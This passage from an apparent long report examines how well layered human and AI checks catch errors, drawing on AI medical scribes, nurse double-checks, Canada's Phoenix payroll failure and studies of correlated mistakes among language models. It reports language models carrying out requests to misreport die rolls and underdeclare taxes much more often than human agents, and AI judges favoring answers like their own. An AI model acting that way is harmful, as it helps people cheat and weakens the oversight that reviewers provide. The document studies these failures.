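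Zhou and colleagues did not send any notes straight from the software to the physician, so their data can't show how many errors physicians would catch in a raw draft. If physicians caught 29 percent, as they did after transcriptionists had corrected the text, about 5,800 errors would remain, or 27 per note instead of 1.5. But their catch rate on raw drafts could be higher or lower. The errors they saw in the study were probably harder to spot than average, since transcriptionists had already removed the obvious nonsense. The physicians may also have read less carefully because they knew a professional had been through the text. Faced with a raw draft, they might pay more attention, or they might tire of correcting 38 errors in every note.

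The physicians seemed to read for medical meaning, since they caught about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them and 27 percent of the other errors. Even so, 16 signed notes contained the marks that transcriptionists leave when they can't make out a word, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. In another note, a physician had dictated oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software left out "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back.

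Zhou and colleagues also cite a study of breast imaging reports that found a major error in 23 percent of those produced with speech recognition, compared with 4 percent of those dictated and transcribed conventionally. These are the rates before adjustment for other differences between the reports, but the gap suggests that physicians don't fully make up for a missing transcriptionist.

In an earlier study, however, the same researchers found only 0.45 errors per 100 words in notes that clinicians typed themselves, about the same rate as in the dictated notes after a transcriptionist had edited them. The transcriptionists were mostly correcting errors that the software had made. A hospital would gain much less from employing them if its physicians typed well or its software were much better.

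### Errors in notes drafted by AI

Software has improved since 2016, and its job has changed. An AI scribe drafts a note from the conversation between clinician and patient. It has to choose what to include, so it can leave out something important. It can also insert something nobody said, which researchers call a hallucination. Usually no transcriptionist checks the draft before it reaches the clinician.

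*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 percent of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5 percent, and wrongly included or misattributed information in 9.3 percent. In 5.3 percent, at least one error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft added an instruction the physician had not given, to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

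The physicians were rating drafts of their own consultations, usually within hours, so the figures include only the errors they noticed. Taylor and colleagues did not count the errors that remained in the signed notes. Of the 960 notes for which they had editing data, physicians signed 14.9 percent without changing a word. If those unedited notes were as likely as any others to contain a serious error, about 0.8 percent of all notes, or roughly 60 in the pilot, would have entered the record with one. The real number could be lower if physicians left notes unchanged because they were correct, or higher if they edited other notes but missed the serious errors.

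Tests in Ontario, Canada, gave a worse impression. All 20 AI scribes that officials evaluated had at least one problem, according to a summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026). More than half included incorrect medical information, 45 percent fabricated content and 30 percent left things out. These are shares of products, so they don't measure how often a given product made a mistake. According to JMIR, physicians also objected that the tests took place in 2024 and left out the clinician's review.

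*For the record*, a review of 57 studies by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites research that found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the sentences in AI-drafted notes. The notes also omitted 3.45 percent of the sentences in the transcripts. About 44 percent of the hallucinations and 17 percent of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

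People also leave things out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one fabrication. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for each of the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes lacked the same item as the AI draft. The fabrication recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one did not.

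The five-out-of-six result covers a single error. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a larger 2025 experiment, which tested human review of messages to patients instead of notes. Twenty primary care physicians handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. According to Epocrates, physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts without any edits. Yet 90 percent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

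That is a catch rate of about one third, far below the 96 percent that a physician would have needed to replace the transcriptionists. The two figures describe different tasks and errors, and physicians may take less care in a simulation than with a real patient. But they suggest that an employer shouldn't assume a high catch rate just because an expert signs the document.

Omissions are a particular problem for a reviewer because, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*, a note does not show what is missing from it. If the scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may never learn that the patient mentioned it, and later notes, referrals and AI summaries may repeat the gap. A clinician who was in the room might remember the symptom. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians reviewing 248 AI-drafted notes added 18,140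 words and deleted only 2,274. Some additions were probably things nobody had said aloud, such as examination findings, but the reviewers were clearly supplying what the drafts lacked. Someone who wasn't present and had only the draft could not have done so.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

The escape formula uses the second checker's catch rate for errors the first checker missed. An employer usually knows, at best, each checker's catch rate when working alone. Using those rates in the formula assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent, meaning the second checker is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

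Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of errors that each checker would miss working alone. If their misses are independent, both miss a share *m*₁*m*₂. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share is larger, by an amount that depends on the correlation *r* between their misses:

share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each error scores 1 if a checker misses it and 0 if the checker catches it, so a checker's scores have mean *m* and standard deviation √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The correlation between two checkers is the rate at which both miss an error minus *m*₁*m*₂, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rearranging this gives the formula.

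For two checkers who each miss 10 percent of errors:

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the correlation between the two checkers' misses is 0.5, 5.5 times as many errors escape as the employer expects from multiplying their miss rates. If the correlation is 1, the second checker catches no errors that the first missed.

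The physicians' low catch rate in the transcription study could have a similar explanation. Even if they would have caught 80 percent of the errors in the software's raw drafts, a correlation of 0.31 between their misses and the transcriptionists' would mean they caught only 29 percent of the errors the transcriptionists left. The published counts are equally consistent with physicians who would catch only 29 percent of the errors in the raw drafts. At the 80 percent rate, removing the transcriptionists would leave about 1,630 errors, five times the number in the signed notes. At the 29 percent rate, it would leave nearly eighteen times the number in the signed notes. An employer who has only the before-and-after counts can't tell which loss to expect.

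Two checkers are more likely to miss the same error when it is hard for anyone to see, or when both look at the same incomplete record. Checkers who know different things can do better. The transcriptionist had the recording and the physician had met the patient, so each could in principle catch errors that the other had no way of spotting. In the prescribing study, the administrator who called across the room at Clover knew about a weekend request that was not on the clerk's screen.

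### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. The benefit of this second check has been hard to demonstrate, even though it seems like a clear case for multiplying the two nurses' miss rates to estimate how many errors get past both.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often staff did the check. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

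Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, offer a likely reason. They observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and recorded how each check took place. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams, right?" Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92 percent of these and an independent check for 1 percent, or 36 doses.

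Where the policy required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between doses that got one and doses that didn't. Few doses went without one, so the comparison is imprecise and could miss a moderate benefit. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because so few were done. Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. Checks may work better when a nurse has a reason to ask for one, or careful nurses may ask for more checks.

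Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. A hospital that dropped the primed checks might lose little protection and give nurses more time for other work. Independent checks might be better still, but someone would have to test that.

### Can an extra checker make things worse?

Duplication, the usual reason given to employers for removing a second checker, can protect against failure. The political scientist Martin Landau made this case for government in a 1969 article that opens with an emergency landing. The plane's rudder had a problem, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and credited its reliability to this redundancy. An overlapping government agency could similarly protect against another agency's failure.

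Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* cites an example from Jonathan Bendor, a later writer on the subject. If a car has two independent brake circuits that each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred. With a third circuit, all three fail one time in a thousand. As before, multiplying the failure rates depends on the circuits failing independently.

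After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make a facility less secure, and described three ways redundancy backfires.

In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes several safeguards fail together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives the example of volcanic ash stopping all four engines of a Boeing 747. An extra component can also be the cause. Sagan imagined aircraft engines that, in 40 percent of their failures, catch fire or explode and destroy the other engines. Suppose that each engine fails on one flight in ten, an unrealistically high rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. A plane with one engine is lost on 10 percent of flights. With two engines, the figure drops to 8.2 percent because the second can often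 take over. With three, it rises to 11.5 percent because the third engine increases the risk of a destructive fire or explosion by more than it reduces the risk of all the engines failing separately. Boeing used a similar analysis in deciding to give the 777 two engines.

Unlike redundant brake circuits, people may take less care if they expect a colleague to catch the problem. Sagan calls this social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. But Norman offers no evidence that a smaller group would have caught the error, and the reviewers could all have missed it for other reasons, such as working from the same drawings.

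The last is overcompensation, when people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before the launch, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay when a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a backup O-ring. But the cold affected both O-rings. Overcompensation is only one explanation, because others have blamed pressure to launch on schedule or an engineering culture that had come to accept such risks.

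Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that these effects are plausible but that nobody had public data on how strong they are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Six guards are then completely useless. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard cuts everyone's effectiveness to a fixed fraction of what it was. The results below follow from combining the guards as if each acted independently, with the reduced effectiveness:

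| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points | Everyone keeps 85% | Everyone keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second row is the relevant one for an employer thinking of going from two checkers to one. Even on Sagan's assumptions, two checkers are better than one. Shirking would have to cut each person's catch rate from 75 to 50 percent before the second checker added no protection. There is a much stronger case against adding a sixth reviewer than for removing the second.

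Bunn also pointed out that people can make each other more effective. Guards who feel hopelessly outnumbered may run away, but with more colleagues they would be more likely to stay and fight. A larger force can also require that two people always be present for critical tasks. The clerk and supervisor in Suchman's accounting office helped each other in a similar way.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), which simulated adding guards to a security system, supports some of Sagan's argument. Common-mode failures made the system less secure as guards were added. Shirking made it inefficient and worsened the effect of common-mode failures. Overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode failure. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they don't supply the real-world data that Bunn wanted.

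Landau's argument and the guard calculations assume that everyone means well. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do, to model agencies with their own aims. In the model, giving a task to several agencies can help a political leader whose aims differ from theirs. It helps less if even one agency has roughly the same aims as the leader, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the effort to the others. A leader who can take the task away from an agency that performs badly may not need a duplicate.

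This suggests keeping a second checker in an office when the first could gain from an error, such as a salesperson who approves their own expenses. If the first checker badly wants to get the answer right, adding a second may mainly make both less careful.

### Checking one AI model with another

An employer might replace a payroll clerk with one AI model and the clerk's supervisor with another. The procedure would still have two checks, but their value would depend on how often both models make mistakes on the same cases.

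Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 large language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If two models picked at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

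In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. This is a more direct problem for checking, since a reviewer that favors answers like its own is likely to approve errors it would have made itself.

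These results come from test questions and older models, so they don't give a value of *r* for payroll or medical notes. More capable models can still be the safer choice when their errors are highly correlated. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors independently let 1 percent through, while two that each miss 1 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, let through 0.5 percent. Correlation does reduce the value of the second model, which in this example catches only half of what the first one misses, instead of the 99 percent it would catch if their errors were independent.

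AI medical scribes are an example closer to office work. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two companies' products on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors. The first product repeated 11 of them in its notes and the second repeated 12. Of the ten errors in interpreting what the patient said, the first repeated eight and the second repeated all ten, so they shared at least eight errors. Given these totals, the correlation between the two products' errors must be between 0.29 and 0.70. Twenty errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but using the second product to check the first would clearly have done little for these patients.

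Speech recognition systems also share weaknesses. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Google's and Amazon's systems misrecognized sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90 percent of the time. A patient may use these sounds to answer a question about symptoms. If both systems omit the sound, comparing their transcripts won't recover it.

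Comparing two models also produces false alarms. O'Kane and colleagues report that when different scribes documented the same consultation, only 35.8 percent of their statements were consistent. Most of the differences may be harmless, since two good notes can include different details, but someone would have to review them.

Giving the second checker different information is likely to help more than using a model from a different supplier. A model that reviews a payroll run could receive the signed timesheets and last month's payments as well as the first model's summary. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic. A person and an AI may also miss different things, which is one reason for trials in which AI replaces one of the two people who read each mammogram.

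An employer can test whether two checkers tend to miss the same errors before removing either one. Bunn recommended learning from exercises in which mock attackers try to get past the guards, and researchers did something similar when they gave 20 physicians faulty drafts. An employer could plant 200 known errors in copies of past documents and have each checker review them separately. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, they should have about two misses in common. If they have 11 in common, the correlation between their misses is 0.5.

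## What happened when Canada cut its pay advisers before its new payroll system worked?

Between 2012 and early 2016, Canada's federal government eliminated about 1,200 of its roughly 2,000 pay adviser positions because it expected new payroll software called Phoenix to make most of the advisers unnecessary. It launched Phoenix in February 2016 without testing it as a complete system. By April 2017, about half of federal employees had an error in their paychecks.

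The old arrangement had problems too. The payroll software was 40 years old, and the department in charge of federal pay, now called Public Services and Procurement Canada, described it as "close to imminent collapse". Pay advisers changed jobs often. In 2007, public servants sent ministers many complaints about long delays in processing their pay. These details come from *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a study the government commissioned from the consulting firm Goss Gilroy Inc. in 2017. The consultants reviewed documents and spoke to more than 150 people.

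In 2009 the government approved two projects. One would replace the software that paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. The other would move pay services for 46 of those departments, which employed about 70 percent of federal staff, to a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The remaining 55 departments kept their own advisers, about 800 in all. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected 460 advisers and 90 support staff at Miramichi to replace 1,200 positions, saving about $70 million a year starting in the software's first year (all amounts are in Canadian dollars).

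### What the advisers knew

Pay advisers processed pay, advised employees about it and corrected errors. Some of the work was simple, such as changing a bank account number, but other requests needed someone who knew the government's pay rules. Collective agreements with unions had created more than 80,000 of these rules.

Suppose an analyst fills in for a manager in March and the paperwork arrives in May. An adviser has to check whether the analyst did the job for long enough to earn a higher rate, known as acting pay, under the relevant collective agreement. The adviser then works out that rate and pays the difference for the weeks already paid at the usual rate. Late paperwork like this was normal, and more than half of all transactions applied to a date at least 60 days in the past.

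Goss Gilroy Inc. heard that some project executives dismissed concerns by saying they were "replacing a giant calculator". The software calculated pay, but someone had to give it the right hours, dates and rates, and notice when the answer was wrong. Most of the people the consultants spoke to admitted that hardly anyone except the advisers understood what it took to pay people accurately. The consultants suggested that decision-makers may have undervalued this expertise because the advisers were junior employees. A correct paycheck also looks the same whether or not an adviser had to fix it, as with the finished file in Suchman's accounting office.

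The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that the pay department did not draw on other departments' experience with complex requests or give them a complete list of the software's functions to review. The pay department also never completed the final round of testing by pay advisers. A new adviser can take several years to learn the job, yet the government set up no formal way for departing advisers to pass on what they knew.

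### Work that managers did not know they had

The government planned for employees and managers to enter more information themselves. By 2012 it attributed $17.6 million of the expected annual savings to this "self-service". Much of this was work moved from pay advisers, and moving it would save money only if managers did it quickly and correctly.

Many managers were unprepared. According to Goss Gilroy Inc., administrative staff and pay advisers had unofficially been doing some of the managers' pay duties. A planner could easily have overlooked this work. Before Phoenix, managers could also approve hours after a pay period ended and correct mistakes later. Phoenix needed their approval by the end of the period. If it came late, an adviser had to adjust the pay by hand, which was harder than the task the manager had missed.

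Fewer than half of line managers took part in the training. Much of it used paper or screenshots instead of working software, and some was out of date by the time people attended because the software kept changing. Trainers did not always tell managers that some tasks would be new to them, or explain why late approvals mattered. Managers with many staff struggled to enter everything by the new deadlines.

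### How layoff notices made it harder to wait

In October 2014, the government notified over 700 advisers that it would eliminate their positions. The notices took effect on April 1, 2016. Many advisers found other work before then, which left departments short of staff while they still used the old software. The unprocessed requests went to Miramichi.

The notices also made it harder to postpone the launch. Withdrawing or delaying them would have broken provisions the government had negotiated with the unions, and only the most senior officials could seek an exception. In January 2016, the pay department warned deputy ministers, the civil servants who head each department, about the risks of waiting. One was that the government would have too little money and, after the cuts, too few pay advisers to keep the old system running.

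The government could still have delayed the launch. The pay department had already moved it from late 2015 to February and April 2016, and Goss Gilroy Inc. heard that other projects had asked for more money and received it. But the project's executives kept reporting good progress, so the officials who could have approved an exception had little reason to think the project needed one.

### A launch with more than 100 functions missing

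In 2012 IBM, which the government had hired to help build Phoenix, estimated that the job would cost $274 million. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that approves federal spending, had allowed $155 million. The executives removed or deferred more than 100 pay functions instead of asking for more money. One was the automatic processing of retroactive acting pay, so an adviser would have to process the analyst's late paperwork by hand.

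The pay department had identified 984 functions that Phoenix needed at launch. When the Office of the Auditor General of Canada checked 111 of them, 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed tests that the department never repeated. The executives had also planned a pilot in one department, but cancelled it in June 2015 because the software had major defects and they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch.

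In January 2016, the pay department told deputy ministers that Phoenix still had more than 100 defects, but that the department had manual solutions for them. Those solutions relied heavily on pay advisers, whose numbers the government was cutting.

Three outside reviews recommended going ahead. But the reviewers had spoken only to people working on the project, so they were likely to miss whatever the project team missed. Gartner, a consulting company, warned less than two weeks before the launch that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before they launched Phoenix in 34 departments on February 24. The other 67 followed on April 21.

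### What happened to people's pay

The queue of unprocessed pay requests at Miramichi grew quickly. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) gives these counts for the 46 departments that used the centre:

| Date | Outstanding requests | Employees waiting |
|---|---|---|
| January 31, 2015, with hiring at Miramichi complete | 41,774 | 15,480 |
| January 31, 2016, just before the launch | 95,589 | 35,912 |
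| April 30, 2016, just after the last departments joined | 206,223 | 72,182 |
| June 30, 2017 | 494,534 | 152,517 |

By June 2017, employees were waiting more than three months on average for the centre to process a request, and about 49,000 people had waited over a year.

The auditors also checked a sample of paychecks from all departments. About 30 percent of employees had an error in April 2016 and 51 percent had one in April 2017. Errors included late payments as well as wrong amounts. The 30 percent doesn't measure the old system alone, because 120,000 employees had already moved to Phoenix. By the end of June 2017, the government owed 51,000 employees $228 million and had overpaid 59,000 employees by $295 million.

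Phoenix also weakened a formal control. Departments had to review their employees' pay before it went out, but the pay department restricted access to the software and often announced at the last minute when it would be available. Reviewers had to work evenings and weekends, and sometimes could not do the review at all. If they missed an error, correcting it added another request to the queue.

### The cost of repairing it

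The pay department opened new offices around the country and hired more advisers. The government expected to add close to 1,400 staff to the 550 at Miramichi, more than the 1,200 positions it had eliminated. The 1,400 included people whom other departments had hired, reassigned or planned to hire. The government had hoped to save $210 million over the first three years, but now expected to spend $540 million on repairs.

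Even that estimate proved far too low. The government has spent nearly $5 billion responding to Phoenix's failures since 2017, according to PIPSC's *Ten years after Phoenix*, a statement by a union of government professionals. That figure covers the whole failure, so not all of it can be attributed to cutting the advisers. Later totals may be harder to find because the Treasury Board has recommended that the costs no longer be published, according to PSAC's *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by the union that represented the advisers.

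The Pay Centre is still expensive to run. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) lists $318.4 million for the centre and its advisers in the 2025–26 financial year, for work on both old requests and current pay.

### Ten years later

In May 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada, the pay department, told a parliamentary committee that the number of waiting transactions had fallen by 65 percent since its peak in January 2018. It attributed the improvement to more advisers, bulk processing and better automation, including AI tools (*Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2026). On March 25, 2026, 206,000 transactions were still waiting. The department counted 132,000 of them as late, including 92,000 that were over a year old.

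The department's monthly figures add up to about 1.49 million transactions processed in the twelve months to March 2026. Software handled 23 percent of them, and staff still handled the rest.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 late transactions at the end of September 2025, compared with the department's count of about 186,000. The department excluded the time it spent waiting for documents from other departments and verifying its advisers' work. The auditors included both, because employees have to wait either way.

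The department reports that pay was 98.4 percent accurate in 2025, while the auditors report that 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. Both figures can be true. If 98.4 percent of individual paychecks are correct and errors occur at random, about 34 percent of employees will have at least one error in a year of 26 paychecks.

The government now plans to replace Phoenix, along with about 30 separate human resources systems, with Dayforce. The preliminary cost estimate is $4.2 billion, not including what departments will spend to switch. The auditors concluded that the government was managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money. But the project was still in its planning phase, and they did not examine how the government was developing or testing the software.

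Some of the old risks remain. The government has made slow progress in simplifying its pay rules, so it is paying for additions to Dayforce to handle them. The auditors found three in development, and by May 2026 the pay department planned nine. In January 2026 the department shortened the schedule by three years, aiming to move everyone by March 2031. This would reduce the cost of running two systems at once, but the auditors warned that it could leave less time to test the software, train staff and clear the queue. The first three organizations are due to switch in 2027–28.

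### How much of the damage came from losing the advisers?

The best evidence comes from July 2015, before Phoenix, when advisers at Miramichi were still using the old software. Each could handle about 150 employees' files, while advisers in the departments had averaged 184. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada attributed the low figure largely to a lack of training and experience, because many of the old advisers had not moved to Miramichi. Replacing them with newcomers therefore seems to have cut each adviser's output by up to 18 percent, although some of the drop could have come from working in a new office far from the employees.

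The cut in numbers mattered more. The centre was due to take on 184,000 employees' files, and its 460 advisers could cope only if each handled 400:

| Files per adviser | Basis | Files that 460 advisers could handle | Share of the 184,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Actual pace at Miramichi in 2015 | 69,000 | 38% |
| 184 | Average before the move | 84,640 | 46% |
| 200 | Expected after the move | 92,000 | 50% |
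| 400 | Expected with Phoenix | 184,000 | 100% |

At the 2015 pace, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of positions the government had cut. The queue would have grown even if Phoenix had worked as well as the old software, because each adviser had to become 2.7 times as productive to keep up. The executives knew about the shortfall, but they transferred the second half of the files without hiring more advisers or changing the target.

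The queue was already growing before the launch, from about 42,000 requests to 96,000 in a year. The auditors blamed centralization, but some of the increase came from departments that were still transferring their files, so the increase overstates how far the advisers were falling behind. After the launch, the queue grew about five times as fast. By then the centre had twice as many files and new software with missing functions, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

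Phoenix's missing functions clearly did a lot of harm, and keeping all 1,200 advisers would not have fixed the software. About a quarter of the outstanding requests in 2017 concerned acting pay, which Phoenix was originally supposed to process automatically. Advisers could not use parts of the software for about five of the ten working days in each pay cycle, because entering certain data while it was calculating pay caused errors. Phoenix also could not automatically apply the complicated shift rules for nurses, prison officers and others who made up almost a tenth of the workforce.

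The auditors' reports do not show whether the 55 departments that kept their advisers had fewer pay errors or corrected them faster than the others. If pay in those 55 departments had stayed accurate, that would be strong evidence against the staff cuts. But the auditors could not obtain the number of outstanding requests there, and they did not publish separate error rates for the two groups. They did examine seven departments that used Phoenix, including two that processed their own pay, and all seven had serious difficulty giving the system accurate information on time. This suggests that keeping the advisers was not enough to avoid trouble.

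The queue was still growing in June 2017, even after Canada had hired people back. This could mean that the software was the main problem, or that the new advisers were a poor substitute for the ones who had left.

Unions, auditors and consultants have emphasized different causes. PIPSC blames the government for cutting expertise before the system was ready. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, but PSAC was right when it repeatedly warned during the project that 550 people could not run the centre. The auditors called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Their 2018 audit did not examine the events that led to the centralization of the advisers, so its focus on management doesn't show that the staff cuts were harmless.

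Goss Gilroy Inc. concluded that the government had underestimated how complex the whole change was, and that misjudging the advisers' role was part of that mistake. The consultants relied mainly on what people told them after the failure was notorious, when it was easy to say that the warning signs had been obvious. In 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada similarly blamed the failure on underestimating what it would take to change the software and centralize the staff at the same time.

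The explanations are compatible. The software and late paperwork would have caused many errors even if every adviser had stayed, but losing the advisers left too few experienced people to correct those errors and made it harder to postpone the launch. The evidence does not support putting a percentage on each cause, because the government needed the advisers most when the software failed.

Goss Gilroy Inc. suggested a different order. The government would first have changed its pay procedures and trained managers, then updated the human resources systems and cleaned up their data. Next it would have built the new payroll software and trained experienced advisers to use it, cutting positions only as the software reduced the work. Finally, it would have moved the remaining advisers to a central office. Canada instead began moving advisers in 2012, four years before the software was in use.

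## Do human intermediaries restrain wrongdoing, and would AI agents do the same?

Canada's pay advisers corrected mistakes, but intermediaries can also obstruct something their boss wants done. Suppose a manager tells a payroll clerk to start paying a relative who doesn't work there. The clerk might refuse, ask for the employment contract, leave the form in a tray until the auditors visit, or mention it to a friend in another department.

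The argument that AI would weaken this restraint has four steps:

1. People in charge can rarely carry out a harmful order alone. Someone else has to enter the payment, send the letter or delete the file.
2. Some of those people will refuse, delay, leak or ask questions.
3. The person in charge knows this, and so may never give the order.
4. Software that does the work instead removes these chances, unless its designers build in something equivalent.

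The second step doesn't require most people to be brave. If each person in an illegal scheme independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, a scheme that needs ten people has a 40 percent chance of being reported (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a hundred people, the chance is over 99 percent. A hundred copies of one AI model would add much less protection, because they would tend to make the same decision.

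The 5 percent figure is invented, and people in one office do not decide independently, since they watch each other and answer to the same boss. A report also achieves nothing unless someone with power acts on it. Still, the arithmetic shows why a wrongdoer might prefer a small staff.

### What people ask a machine to do

Experiments have tested the second and fourth steps. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had people report ten die rolls that they saw in private. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so honest reporting would pay 35 cents on average and always reporting a six would pay 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

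| How participants reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if 1, report 1" | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The pattern was almost identical in two studies, with 597 and 801 participants. Participants in the second study could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for machines cover the roughly half who chose to delegate.

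Köbis and colleagues think that people are more comfortable cheating when they can give vague instructions. Someone who writes rules has to state the lie explicitly, by typing "if 1, report 6", while someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine.

The 15 percent honesty rate probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings was for complete accuracy, so people choosing at random would have been fully honest about 14 percent of the time. But the researchers got the same main results when they used the reported numbers instead of these categories, so the way people gave instructions did matter.

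A manager can be just as vague with a human employee. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI agent. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked for more cheating from the AI than from the human.

### How often people and machines obeyed

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to another 975 people, who were paid for complying, and to large language models. When an instruction asked for full cheating, Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 percent of the time. Many of the human agents reported the true rolls, although it cost them money.

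A further study used a tax game in which participants earned money by sorting numbers, then declared their income and paid 35 percent of the declared amount to the Red Cross. They requested slightly more cheating from AI agents, telling them to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average, versus 85 percent for human agents. The models complied with dishonest requests less often than in the die-roll task, but still more than half the time. Across both tasks, AI agents carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 25 to 40 percent.

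The wording of the requests doesn't explain this gap. When the researchers swapped the instructions in the die-roll task, the models still obeyed the ones written for people, and many people still refused the ones written for machines.

Clerks may refuse more or less often than these participants did. The participants acting as agents risked losing a small payment, while a clerk who refuses a manager may risk a job. But falsifying a payroll is a crime, which gives the clerk a good reason to refuse. In a supplementary study, participants who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or AI. A dishonest manager who can choose staff would therefore probably be refused less often than average.

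### Telling the AI not to cheat

The researchers tried to reduce the models' compliance by adding one of three messages. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and the second was a statement that reporting a die roll inaccurately is dishonest. The third and strictest was a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put the message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's request.

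All of this helped to some extent in the die-roll task, and the strict ban at the end of the request worked best. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually stopped complying whichever message it received, but the messages had less effect on the newer models. In the tax game, the specific reminder had no significant effect when it was in the standing instructions.

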